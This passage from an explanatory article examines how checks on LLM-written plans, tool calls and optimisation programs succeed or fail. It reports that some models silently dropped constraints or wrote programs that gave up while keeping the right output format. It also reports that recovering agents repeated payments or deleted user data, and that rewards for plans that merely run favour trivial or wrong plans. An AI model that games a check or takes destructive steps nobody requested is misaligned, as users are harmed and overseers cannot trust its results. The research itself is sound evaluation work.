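| Own search algorithm | 60.9% | 81.2% | 85.6% |
| Constraints in Python | 83.9% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| Constraints in MiniZinc | 88.8% | 92.4% | 92.5% |

Using a solver improved these shares because the model no longer had to write the search, where errors can also go unnoticed. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a square-packing program that gave up after a fixed amount of searching and put every square in the same corner, but its output had the right format. A program from DeepSeek-V3.2 for a chessboard puzzle fell back on listing squares row by row, with the comment "hope for the best".

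When the constraints were written in Python, 939 answers failed the verifier. Of these, 837 violated the correct formulation's constraints, and 87 satisfied them but were not the best answer. Wang and colleagues examined the programs behind 750 of the 837 and attributed the failures to four causes. The share attributed to each cause is rough, because they generally assigned one main cause to all the failures on a problem.

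The largest group, 38%, came from constraints the model had silently dropped. The problem descriptions contain four to ten constraints, often spread over several paragraphs. If a model writes down seven out of nine, the solver finds the best answer under those seven and reports success, with no indication that two are missing.

Another 36% came from models and the verifier using different output conventions. In a problem about matching kidney donors with patients, all three models marked an unmatched pair by linking it to itself, which the verifier rejected. The problem description did not specify how to mark unmatched pairs, so many of these failures reflect ambiguity in the benchmark more than mistakes by the models.

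In 16% of cases, the model applied the template of a better-known problem. In one task, the model must find the cheapest trip for buying a list of goods, and the buyer may skip cities. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a visit to every city, as in the travelling salesman problem, which rules out cheaper trips. The last 10% came from misread markers in the data. In a task about routes and fuel, GPT-5.3-Codex took a fuel cost of zero to mean that there was no road, when it meant that travel on the road cost nothing.

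Asking for faster programs introduced further errors. On one problem, GPT-5.3-Codex added an upper limit without proving it, and the limit excluded the best answer. Accuracy on that problem fell from 100% to 43%. Across all the problems, the request for speed changed the two stronger models' accuracy by less than four points in either direction, but it lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by about seven points when that model wrote constraints in Python.

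The verifier could catch these errors because it had a correct formulation of each problem. Comparing only the best value, as in the Gurobi experiment described earlier, would miss errors like the "at most two" rule. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 6,292 optimisation programs and their mathematical descriptions from 13 models. For some models, up to 31.1% of outputs that reached the right value still misdescribed the problem.

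## Can a plan fail a check and still succeed?

Checks can also reject a plan that would have fulfilled the request. How often this happens depends partly on what the executor does when a step fails. A static plan, such as the kettle program, is written in full before it runs, so it stops at its first impossible step. If the planner writes `item.pirce` in the second line, the program crashes there and the customer gets no refund. An agent that chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one can read the error message, correct the spelling and issue the refund.

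A rejection of a static plan is therefore false only if the checker is mistaken. When an agent is running, the checker can be right that a call is impossible and the run can still succeed, because the agent can try something else. Rezaeian and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to remove a contact and supplies a phone number where the tool expects the contact's stored identifier. Both are text, so the call fits the signature, but no contact has the phone number as its identifier. The tool rejects the call and changes nothing. The agent then searches for the phone number, finds the right identifier and removes the contact.

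A failed call can be the only way to learn what a task requires. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated phone on which sending a message fails if mobile service is off, and turning on mobile service fails in low battery mode. The user mentions neither setting. According to the paper, an agent can discover such dependencies only through trial and error, so a checker that rejects every run at its first error would reject some sensible runs.

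### Rejections caused by a faulty check

An outdated record can cause a false rejection as easily as a false pass. If the courier delivers k1 just after the checker reads the order, the checker will reject a refund that has become possible. A missing effect can also cause a false rejection, as in the block-stacking example.

Type rules can be stricter than the tools they describe. If a planner writes the amount in `refund(k1, "30")` as text, a checker that requires a number will reject the call, even if the tool would convert the text and pay 30 pounds. Parsers can also be too strict. In a case from *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder wrote its calls as a JSON block, but the parser required special tags around them, although software could still recover correct calls from the same text.

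In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how the presentation of actions in a tool list affects task success. They rewrote the list in up to 32 equivalent forms, for example by merging several tools into one or nesting their arguments. Their software rejected any call that violated the current form and returned an error that the model could respond to. Success on the same 2,748 tasks ranged from 0% to 97%, depending only on the form. Some failed runs contained no rejected calls, only wrong actions. Even so, many rejections may indicate an awkward tool list rather than a planner that misunderstands its tasks.

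Checks that a language model writes can also be too strict. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the planner writes a set of checks for each task. These checks usually accepted fewer errors than generic ones, but on two sets of programming problems they could be "overly conservative" and flag correct work as wrong.

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a check of finished runs on retail tasks rejected 16 of 92 correct runs (17%) and 83 of 137 wrong ones (61%). In the earlier formula, t = 0.83 and f = 0.39, so a pass raised the chance that a run was correct from 40% to 58%. On a smaller set of airline tasks, the check rejected 7 of 17 correct runs.

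### Separating uninterrupted runs from repaired ones

Rezaeian and colleagues designed their study to distinguish runs that succeed without any invalid call from runs that succeed after one. Their software replays each run's calls in order and stops at the first one that fails any of the four conditions given earlier. It then looks up whether the original run succeeded in the end. They define these measures, among others:

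- First-error depth is the position of the first invalid call. In a run with T calls, it is a number from 1 to T, or T + 1 if every call is valid.
- The trajectory executability rate is the share of runs in which every call is valid.
- The recovery rate is the share of runs with an invalid call that succeed anyway.

In the contact example, the first-error depth is 1. The run counts as a recovery but not as fully executable, even though its second and third calls are valid.

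Let q be the trajectory executability rate, s the share of fully executable runs that succeed, and r the recovery rate. Every run either has an invalid call or doesn't, so:

P(success) = qs + (1 − q)r

A run can succeed without interruption or by recovering from an error. If the success rates of fully executable runs and interrupted runs stay the same, increasing the share of fully executable runs improves overall success only when those runs succeed more often than interrupted ones. An agent that repairs its errors reliably can therefore have a high success rate even if almost none of its runs are fully executable.

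### Three benchmarks and four agent designs

The study uses tasks from three benchmarks. The first is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). In its multi-turn tasks, a scripted user makes a series of requests that involve simulated services, such as a file system or a trading account. In half of these tasks, a tool or a necessary detail is missing at first and arrives a turn later. After each turn, the scorer compares the state of the services with the state that a reference set of calls produces (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026, *CAREFUL-Bench*). It also checks that the model obtained the same results as the reference calls. Extra calls don't lower the score if they don't affect either comparison, so a failed call that changes nothing isn't penalized.

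ToolSandbox has 34 tools and 1,032 test scenarios. A language model plays the user and can answer the agent's questions. The scorer checks for "milestones", events that must happen during the run, and "minefields", events that must not.

The third benchmark, *𝜏³-Bench*, comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent must follow a written company policy while it talks to a simulated customer. One of the original version's creators told SiliconANGLE (2024) that the scorer compares the final database with the expected one. The current version corrects errors in some of the expected actions. Such errors could make correct runs look wrong, as the defective texts did in *Planetarium*.

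Rezaeian and colleagues took 200 tasks from BFCL, 200 from ToolSandbox and all 164 airline and retail tasks. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick, which newer models have since overtaken, in four agent designs:

- ReAct, described earlier, chooses one call at a time without an explicit plan.
- Prompt Planning writes a plan first, but nothing makes the agent follow it.
- Plan-Conditioned ReAct gives the executor an unchecked plan as an explicit guide.
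- Dual-Loop works in the same way, but a language model checks the plan before the executor starts.

Each combination of model and design attempted every task once, for a total of 6,768 runs.

### 138 successes after an invalid call

The most extreme result came from Llama-4 Maverick with Plan-Conditioned ReAct on BFCL. Only 10 of its 200 runs were fully executable, and all 10 succeeded. The other 190 contained an invalid call, but 138 of them (73%) still succeeded. With q = 0.05, s = 1 and r = 0.726, the formula gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 = 0.74, which matches the 148 successes in 200 runs. The first call was invalid in 47% of the runs.

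A check that rejected every run with an invalid call would have prevented 52 failures but also discarded 138 successes. All the fully executable runs succeeded, so a pass would have been excellent evidence of success. But the rejected runs succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 74% for all runs together, so a rejection would have been almost no evidence of failure.

The table shows the BFCL results for all four designs. Each cell gives the share of runs that were fully executable, then the share that succeeded.

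| Agent design | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 69% / 61% | 62% / 52% | 37% / 27% |
| Prompt Planning | 78% / 78% | 79% / 77% | 60% / 56% |
| Plan-Conditioned ReAct | 47% / 94% | 35% / 93% | 5% / 74% |
| Dual-Loop | 94% / 94% | 96% / 96% | 88% / 79% |

Plan-Conditioned ReAct had the lowest executability with every model, but the highest or second-highest success rate. A developer who chose a design by executability would rank it last and pick ReAct, which succeeded least often. On ToolSandbox, Plan-Conditioned ReAct with GPT-5.4 also had the fewest fully executable runs (48%) but the most successes (69%). On the airline and retail tasks, ReAct with GPT-5.4 had the highest executability (95%) and the lowest success rate (43%), although the differences between designs there were small compared with the uncertainty.

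### Why did only one design recover?

On BFCL, Plan-Conditioned ReAct still succeeded in 73% to 90% of its runs that had an invalid call. The other three designs together had 473 such runs, and about two of them succeeded. This is surprising because a failed call carries no penalty in itself, and recovery on BFCL was common in *Switchcraft* (2026), where between 12% and 45% of each model's correct turns included at least one failed call. *Switchcraft* scored each turn separately and started it from the correct state, which makes success easier than in a full conversation, but this alone seems unlikely to explain why the other three designs almost never recovered.

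Rezaeian and colleagues do not explain the gap. The designs may produce different kinds of invalid calls. A plan written in advance can contain identifiers that the planner hasn't looked up, which the executor can easily correct. An agent that works step by step may make invalid calls mainly when it has misunderstood the task. In that case, the recovery rates would be weak evidence of which design is better at repairing the same error.

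Recovery also depends on how the error reaches the model. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish temporary errors, where the model should retry the call, from those where it should change the call and those where it should stop and tell the user. When a temporary error appeared only in the tool's reply, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then used software to repeat the error in a new message to the model, with a sentence of advice about what to do next. This raised success on tasks with visible errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones on one benchmark, but made no measurable difference on another.

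### What checking the plan first changed

Dual-Loop's verifier applies the kinds of check described earlier and also checks whether a plan uses information before collecting it. If it rejects a plan, it identifies the earliest faulty step it found, and the planner tries again, up to a total of five plans. If the verifier rejects all five, the executor proceeds without an approved plan, so a false rejection does not end the run.

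Compared with Plan-Conditioned ReAct, Dual-Loop reduced the number of BFCL runs with an invalid call from 106 to 12 with GPT-5.4, from 130 to 7 with GPT-4.1, and from 190 to 25 with Llama-4 Maverick. On ToolSandbox, the numbers for the same models fell from 103 to 13, from 129 to 8, and from 182 to 40.

The success rate changed much less. On BFCL, it stayed at 94% with GPT-5.4 and rose by three points with GPT-4.1 and five with Llama-4 Maverick. On ToolSandbox, it fell from 69% to 63% with GPT-5.4 and stayed at 62% with GPT-4.1. The check apparently let many runs succeed without an interruption they would otherwise have recovered from, but didn't make many more runs succeed.

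Dual-Loop showed no consistent benefit on the airline and retail tasks. With GPT-5.4, 93% of runs were fully executable under both designs, so the check had few invalid calls to prevent. With Llama-4 Maverick, the share fell from 60% to 51%. The success rate was four or five points lower with Dual-Loop for all three models, although these differences are within the margin of error.

Invalid calls weren't the main problem on these tasks. With GPT-5.4 and ReAct, about 44% of the fully executable runs succeeded, so most of the failures had no invalid call. With GPT-4.1 and ReAct, 14 of the 26 runs with an invalid call succeeded (54%), compared with roughly 45% of the fully executable runs. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that an invalid call made failure more likely.

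In a separate experiment on these tasks, Rezaeian and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same initial plans with and without verification. Allowing up to five rounds of verification changed the share of fully executable runs by 0.6 points (interval −1.8 to 3.0) and added about 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per task. In another condition, they told the executor that the plan had been accepted, although no model had checked it. Success fell by 7.3 points (interval 1.2 to 14.0). Executors may be less likely to depart from a plan described as accepted, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

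Each agent in the study attempted each task only once, so the intervals do not reflect how much an agent's results would vary between attempts. Dual-Loop also uses extra computation, so the check may not account for all of its gains on BFCL and ToolSandbox. Rezaeian and colleagues did not compare Dual-Loop with software that forces every call into the right format, which might have prevented some of the same errors.

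### When a repaired error still matters

The failed attempt to remove a contact did no harm because the tool rejected it before changing anything. Repairs are riskier when earlier steps have already taken effect.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied this problem in agents that write short programs to operate simulated shopping, payment and email services. A program might add an item to a cart, create an address and then crash while placing the order. In 1,897 cases, a program failed after at least one call that writes data. In 70.6% of them, the agent rewrote the program and issued the same calls again.

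Trofimov and Novikov replayed a random sample and compared the databases before and after each recovery. In 143 cases, the failed program had demonstrably changed something and they could determine the outcome. In 30 of these, the agent then did something the task did not allow and had not undone it by the end of the run. After weighting the sample, they estimate a violation rate of 24.6% (interval 15.6 to 34.4). In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated an action that had already taken effect. In the other 10, it deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the runs came from old models and nearly all of the 143 cases involved shopping, so the rate may differ for newer models or other tasks.

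An action can take effect even when it returns an error. If the payment service takes too long to respond, the refund may have gone through without the confirmation arriving, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice. *UndoBench* (2026) simulates failures that occur after the change is made but before it is acknowledged. Some of its simulated services recognise a repeated request by its identifying key, but others, including one that pages staff about an emergency, do not. Recognising the key prevents a second payment, but *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that suppressing duplicates did not reveal whether the original action had taken effect.

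Papers differ on which of these actions are irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) lists completed financial settlements and deleted account archives as irreversible. *UndoBench* classes an emergency page as irreversible but an international wire transfer as compensatable, meaning that a later action can make up for it.

A test of the final outcome may miss the damage. Trofimov and Novikov cite an experiment in which the scorer of τ²-bench, the predecessor of τ³-bench, accepted a duplicated refund. When Kovalenko and Redchych re-scored BFCL runs from 11 open models to count destructive calls that the user had not requested, such as deleting files or sending messages, the leading model's score fell by 14.5 points. Rezaeian and colleagues use the benchmarks' own tests of success, so some of their recovered runs may have caused similar damage.

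An agent that is unsure whether to pay or delete something can ask the user first, but BFCL scores this as a failure. According to *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), a task fails if the model makes no call in a turn where the reference makes one, and the scripted user never answers questions. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who could answer, models that asked questions gained up to four points, mostly by clarifying the request. Asking for permission contributed little because the models rarely did so before a destructive call.

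## Does pushing plans to pass the checks make them more correct?

Developers also use checks to change what a planner writes. They can restrict it to steps that the environment accepts, send error messages back so that it repairs its plan, or train it on plans that pass. These methods tend to raise the pass rate, but whether the planner also fulfils more requests depends on why its plans were failing.

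Suppose a planner omits the amount and writes `refund(chosen.item_id)`. This plan fails the signature check whichever kettle the planner chose, and adding the amount makes it pass. The repaired plan is correct if the planner chose the cheaper kettle, but if it chose the more expensive one, the repair has removed the only error that would have stopped the wrong refund.

### Replacing each step with an allowed one

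In 2022, Huang and colleagues forced household plans into a form that the VirtualHome simulator allows, using models that are now very old. The models wrote plans in ordinary English for 88 tasks. Most of the plans did not run, often because of wording such as "open TV" where the simulator needs "switch on TV".

The researchers listed all 47,522 steps that the simulator allows. A second language model measured how close each allowed step was in meaning to the phrases that the planner proposed. The software then chose the allowed step a with the highest value of

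similarity(â, a) + β × P(â)

Here â is a proposed phrase, P(â) is a score based on the probability the planner assigned to it, and β is a fixed weight. The allowed step replaced the planner's own wording before the planner wrote the next step. The prompt also included a known plan for the most similar task. Ten annotators then judged whether each plan would complete its task.

| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
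|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B, own wording | 18% | 65% |
| Codex 12B, allowed steps | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-3 175B, own wording | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3 175B, allowed steps | 73% | 66% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

Judged correctness fell by 10 to 12 points with both models. The standard errors of the correctness figures are 5 to 8 points, so neither drop is conclusive on its own. Huang and colleagues read the plans and found two main causes. The software handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly, and it sometimes ended a plan early because no allowed step was similar enough.

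The simulator caused part of the problem because it lacks some actions that the tasks require. This also limited the people who wrote plans, because their editing software only let them use steps the simulator allows. All of their plans ran, but only 65.91% were judged correct by at least 70% of the annotators.

Forcing plans into the allowed steps produced many more usable plans, meaning plans that were both executable and correct, even though judged correctness fell. With Codex's own wording, at most 18% of plans can have been both, because only 18% were executable. With allowed steps, 79% were executable and 55% were judged correct. Those shares add up to about 133%, so at least 33% of plans must have been both. For GPT-3, the share that was both rose from at most 8% to at least 39%. The method also produced many executable plans that were wrong.

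A high executability rate can also come from plans that ignore the request. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, a much weaker model, wrote executable plans more than twice as often as Codex did in its own wording (39% against 18%). Most of these plans repeated the example in the prompt, which was for a different task. GPT-2's plans also averaged about four steps, while plans written by people averaged nearly ten, and a shorter plan has fewer preconditions to violate.

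### Making executability a requirement

*Parsel* went further and required every plan to be executable. For each of the same 88 tasks, Codex wrote eight outlines, and the system searched for versions that would run. It found an executable plan for every task, while Huang and colleagues' method had found one for 86.

The paper attributes the perfect executability score to the system's requirement that selected plans be executable. It also calls executability a "less insightful metric than human evaluation" because it does not meaningfully reflect how likely a plan is to complete the task.

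Twenty participants then ranked executable plans from both systems by how accurately they accomplished the task. They preferred a *Parsel* plan to the older system's plan in 69% of comparisons. All the plans had passed the same executability check, so its results could not have shown this difference.

A plan can meet the requirement without completing the task. In one plan for "Wash teeth" from the survey's sample question, the robot grabs a toothbrush, "opens" it, carries it to the bathroom sink and puts it down there, without any step for brushing.

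### Describing the tools more strictly

A gentler approach is to describe the tools more precisely and let the planner write its own calls. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared three ways of doing this on tasks such as using logs to find the cause of a software fault. The agent received tool descriptions in prose, formal schemas with the same information, or schemas plus detailed error messages about invalid arguments.

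| Average per run | Prose | Schemas | Schemas and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that violated the tool's signature | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Well-formed calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Well-formed calls that did not help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Runs that succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three kinds of faulty call add up to about 6.9 per run with prose and 6.8 with schemas, so schemas seem to have replaced malformed calls with useless ones. In this study, only a well-formed call can count as useless, so a drop in malformed calls creates more opportunities for useless ones.

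This is weak evidence about planners in general. Sigdel and Baral tested one model, with only half a billion parameters, on eight tasks, and it never solved any of them. A more capable model might have used the additional valid calls to make progress. The result shows only that formal errors can fall sharply without the model solving any tasks.

### Repairing programs with a compiler

Error messages push a planner to pass the checks after it has made a mistake. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) studied this in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, using 16 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters and 699 C programming tasks. If a program did not compile, the model received it with the compiler's error message and tried again, up to five attempts in total.

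With the compiler, the share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. For most models, the programs' similarity to reference solutions hardly changed. Similarity is a poor measure of correctness, so Kjellberg and colleagues also examined by hand the programs that 16 models wrote for three tasks, 48 without the compiler and 48 with it.

| Verdict | Without compiler | With compiler |
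|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 18 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 14 |

The number of incorrect programs fell by 12, but the number of correct ones rose by only four. Some of the fall was automatic, because a program that didn't compile counted as incorrect.

All four additional correct programs came from two models, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 30B, which together went from one correct program to five. The other 14 models had 11 correct programs both with and without the compiler, although some individual verdicts changed. The Qwen models' first attempts had very little text in common with the reference programs. Most of the least similar outputs in the study contained explanations and no code, so these two models could probably solve some of the tasks but failed to return a program. An error message can be enough to fix this purely formal error completely. One would therefore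 expect the gains to be concentrated in these models, but three tasks are too few to establish the pattern.

The compiler's messages worked best when they pointed to a specific change. On the tasks where the compiler helped most, syntax errors fell by 75% and references to undefined functions by 87%. Programs written in the wrong language fell by only 44%, perhaps because a C compiler reports a Python program as a long series of syntax errors. Most repaired programs were very similar to the previous attempt. Kjellberg and colleagues conclude that the models fixed the errors the compiler reported and left the rest unchanged. If so, errors that the compiler does not detect will usually remain after the repair.

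### The two trucks that had to move in parallel

A repair can also remove something the person asked for. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that plans for groups of machines. In their main example, two trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least one metre apart. A robotic arm then unloads them.

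The language model writes both a plan and a set of formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. One of the formulas is

□(TaskBegin(pick₁) → TaskFinish(move₁))

The symbol □ means "at all times", so the formula requires truck 1 to have arrived whenever the arm has begun to unload it. Software first checks whether the plan contradicts the formulas. If it finds no contradiction, a second program tries to calculate movements for the machines. When this fails, the language model receives a report that names the violated formula and the tasks involved.

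In the example, the contradiction check caught that the first plan started the unloading and the driving at the same time. The next plan sent both trucks in straight lines that crossed at the midpoint, where they would have collided. After a report of the collision, the model sent one truck on a detour of about 37 metres, which was too long for the deadline at one metre per second. After a report about the deadline, the model produced two 20-metre routes that kept the trucks about seven metres apart and preserved everything in the request.

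In other runs, the model responded to the collision report by making the trucks drive one after the other. These movements were safe and the calculation succeeded, so the system reported no error. But the user had asked for the trucks to move in parallel, and Dai and colleagues count these runs as failures. They do not report how many there were.

None of the formulas given for this example requires the trucks to move at the same time. Only the plan's structure requires this, and the model is free to change that structure during a repair. In this case the deadline would rule out moving the trucks one after the other, because two straight trips of about 14 metres would take about 28 seconds in total. With a looser deadline, a repaired plan could move the trucks in turn and still satisfy all the formulas.

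Despite this problem, repair helped a great deal overall. Dai and colleagues tested each model in 140 runs and used scripts and manual inspection to check the results against the original request. The table shows the share of runs that fulfilled the request.

| What the model learned when the calculation failed | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the run ended | 42.1% | 54.3% | 50.0% |
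| Only that an error had occurred | 65.0% | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| Which requirement failed, and where | 76.4% | 87.9% | 81.4% |

With GPT-5 and full reports, the system found feasible movements in 128 of the 140 runs, and 123 of those fulfilled the request, so only 4% of the passing runs were wrong. This rate is probably low because the formulas contain much of the request, including the order of the steps, the deadline and the safe distance. A model that repairs a plan to satisfy them is working towards most of what the user wanted.

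Feedback about preconditions alone gives much less information about the request. In the simulated kitchen described earlier, it nearly eliminated immediate failures, but latent failures increased. The Dual-Loop verifier reduced invalid calls far more than it raised success.

### How many failures produce an error message?

This kind of repair can start only when there is a visible failure. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that solver error messages can help with only 21% to 31% of failures in optimisation modelling, because the rest are not pure coding errors. In those other cases, the program runs without errors but describes the wrong problem. The paper credits the figure to *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025).

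The range is best treated as rough, since Peran and colleagues do not specify which models or tasks it covers. The Gurobi experiment described earlier gives a different impression, because only 18% of the general-purpose models' failures returned the status OPTIMAL, while the rest crashed, ran out of time or showed some other sign of trouble. The two figures can both be right, because a solver also reports a problem when the constraints contradict each other, so a visible failure need not be a coding error.

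Such a report may lead to the wrong repair. Suppose the trader from the earlier example must open exactly two of the three stalls, and the second must be one of them. The program states both rules but adds an invented third, that neighbouring stalls cannot both open. No choice satisfies all three rules, so the solver reports that the problem is infeasible.

- If the model deletes the invented rule, the solver opens the first two stalls and reports 90 pounds a day, which is correct.
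- If the model deletes the rule about opening exactly two stalls, the solver opens only the second and reports 40 pounds.

Both repairs end with the status OPTIMAL. The error message shows that the rules conflict, but choosing the right one to delete requires checking the request.

Asking a model to correct itself without new information can make its answer worse. Peran and colleagues report that models sometimes switch back and forth between right and wrong formulations, or revise code that was already correct. According to *SAC-Opt* (2025), most existing methods for this task cannot verify that the code matches the intended meaning, so they could not detect when a revision made it worse.

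### Filtering the data that a planner learns from

Training can build the same pressure into the planner. The simplest method is to collect examples, discard those that fail a check, and train a model on the rest. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, did this for tool calls. A language model received descriptions of real tools and wrote both a user's request and the calls that should fulfil it. Each entry then went through three filters:

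- The format check required valid JSON and rejected calls to functions or arguments that did not exist.
- The execution check ran each call and discarded the entry if it produced an error.
- The semantic check gave the request, the calls and their results to another language model, which judged whether they matched.

The semantic check is the only filter that uses the user's request. If a user asks for the weather in Palo Alto and Paris and the answer contains a call for only one, the first two filters accept the answer. Liu and colleagues asked four models, all now old, for 40,000 entries each.

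| Model that wrote the entries | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed semantic check | Kept | Semantic failures among entries that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 | 32% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 | 6% |

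(The published counts for Mixtral-8x7B add up to only 39,000.) The last column divides the semantic failures by all entries that passed the execution check. A developer who stopped after that check would have kept all these entries, so up to a third of the training examples would have contained calls that another model flagged as wrong for the request. Liu and colleagues warn that training on such entries can make a model worse.

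These percentages are not true error rates. The judge can reject correct entries and accept wrong ones, and some entries failed because the invented request was impossible to fulfil. Errors that the judge misses can also spread, because the system adds accepted entries to the examples it uses to generate more data.

Liu and colleagues trained two small models on the filtered data. The larger one, with about seven billion parameters, ranked sixth on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard in 2024, ahead of GPT-4o. The ranking doesn't show how much of the model's performance came from the filters and how much came from having 60,000 varied examples.

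In the 2022 household experiment, Huang and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on plans that people had written for other tasks. Executability rose from 26% to 66%, and judged correctness rose from 49% to 65%. This was better than replacing the steps afterwards, which lowered correctness, probably because the human plans showed how to complete a task as well as how to obey the simulator's rules.

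### Training a planner to state preconditions and effects

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, tested several training methods on an extended version of PlanBench, a set of planning problems in plain English. They trained Qwen2-7B, a small model, on eight kinds of task with plans of 3 to 16 actions. They tested it on plans of 17 to 32 actions and on two kinds of task left out of training. They didn't count plans of three actions or fewer as executable, so that the model could not score well with trivial ones.

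One method, a form of chain-of-thought training, taught the model to state before each action the conditions it needed, and afterwards its effects. Another shuffled the sentences in the task descriptions during training. The table also includes two versions with reinforcement learning, discussed below.

| Training method | Unseen tasks: executable | Unseen tasks: valid | Long plans: executable | Long plans: valid |
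|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example plans only | 20.1% | 0% | 42.3% | 34.8% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 75.5% | 0% | 48.3% | 35.0% |
| Shuffled descriptions, conditions and effects | 100% | 0% | 43.0% | 29.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 23.0% | 12.5% | 51.3% | 41.5% |
| Training on corrected mistakes, then reinforcement learning | 71.5% | 0% | 53.6% | 36.3% |

On the unseen tasks, stating conditions and effects made every plan executable, but none reached its goal. Passing the executability check was therefore no evidence that a plan was valid, which is an extreme case of the problem with using executability as a proxy. In training, the model had learned to carry out something like the precondition loop in words, and that loop does not refer to the goal.

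Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn still regard the rise in executability as progress, because a valid plan has to be executable. That reasonably describes what the model had learned, but executability would have been a misleading guide for choosing between methods. The version with 100% executable plans solved none of the unseen tasks, while the version with 23% solved one in eight.

Another method trained the model on plans that contained mistakes followed by corrections. The model learned to flag up to 99% of its wrong steps, but detecting a wrong step does not identify the right one, and the share of valid plans did not increase.

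### Why a reward for running code favours trivial plans

In reinforcement learning, the planner writes several plans for the same request, software gives each one a reward, and training makes the plans with higher rewards more likely. The method Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn used compares each plan's reward with the average reward of the other plans for that request. The difference, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the plan's probability.

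Suppose the planner writes four plans for the kettle request. The table compares two rewards, one for running without an error and one for making the right refund.

| Plan | Reward for running | Advantage | Reward for the right refund | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds k1 for 30 pounds | 1 | +1/3 | 1 | +1 |
| Refunds k2 for 45 pounds | 1 | +1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Fetches the items and stops | 1 | +1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
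| Crashes on a misspelt field | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1/3 |

When plans are rewarded for running, training encourages the wrong refund and the useless plan as strongly as the correct one. Once the planner stops writing plans that crash, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so training has no further effect, even if most plans refund the wrong kettle.

Rewarding plans that run also favours short plans, because they have fewer steps that can fail. Over many rounds of training, this pushes the planner to do as little as possible, unless another part of the reward requires it to finish the task.

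Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn avoided this by rewarding validity. Their reward for a plan P, given a reference plan P*, was

R(P) = 1 if P is valid, and otherwise (length of the longest unbroken run of actions that P shares with P*) / (length of P*)

If the reference plan has eight actions and an invalid plan contains four of them in a row, the reward is 0.5. This partial reward matters because valid plans are rare at first, and a planner that always receives zero has nothing to learn from. But it favours the reference plan, so an invalid plan that nearly completes a different solution may receive very little.

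This reward raised the share of valid long plans from 34.8% to 41.5% (see the table of training methods). The model had trained on a tenth of the long test problems and was tested on the rest. Ordinary training on the same problems helped less, so training on them does not explain the whole gain. The study did not test a reward for executability alone, so it supports the argument about trivial plans only indirectly.

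### Rewards that come from running a solver

Optimisation programs allow a more informative reward, because a solver returns a value as well as a status. *SIRL* (Peran and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver's output as a reward during reinforcement learning. Its 32-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3, both widely used at the time, on most benchmarks.

The benefit of such a reward depends on which part of the output it uses. If the reward only requires the status OPTIMAL, leaving out constraints is a good strategy, because a problem with fewer constraints is more likely to have a solution. The trader's program that opens all three stalls would receive full marks. If the reward also requires the solver's value to match a known answer, that program fails, but the "at most two" version still passes.

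In figures from *ReLoop* (2026), which Peran and colleagues also report, the model with more solvable programs had fewer correct ones. On a set of retail problems with many interacting constraints, the solver found solutions for 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs, but only 0.5% described the problem correctly. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. A reward for solvable programs would therefore have favored DeepSeek-V3.2.

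Known answers can be wrong too. Xiao and colleagues found errors in at least 26.4% of the problems in NL4Opt, a widely used benchmark, and Peran and colleagues put the figure between 15% and 54%, depending on the benchmark. If developers train on data with similar errors, the reward will sometimes penalise correct programs and encourage wrong ones.

Training can also tie a model to one output format. Peran and colleagues report that OptMATH-32B, a model trained to write optimisation programs, dropped from 56.2% to 30% accuracy when users asked it to reason step by step, because the instruction conflicted with the template it had learned.

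### When does the pressure help?

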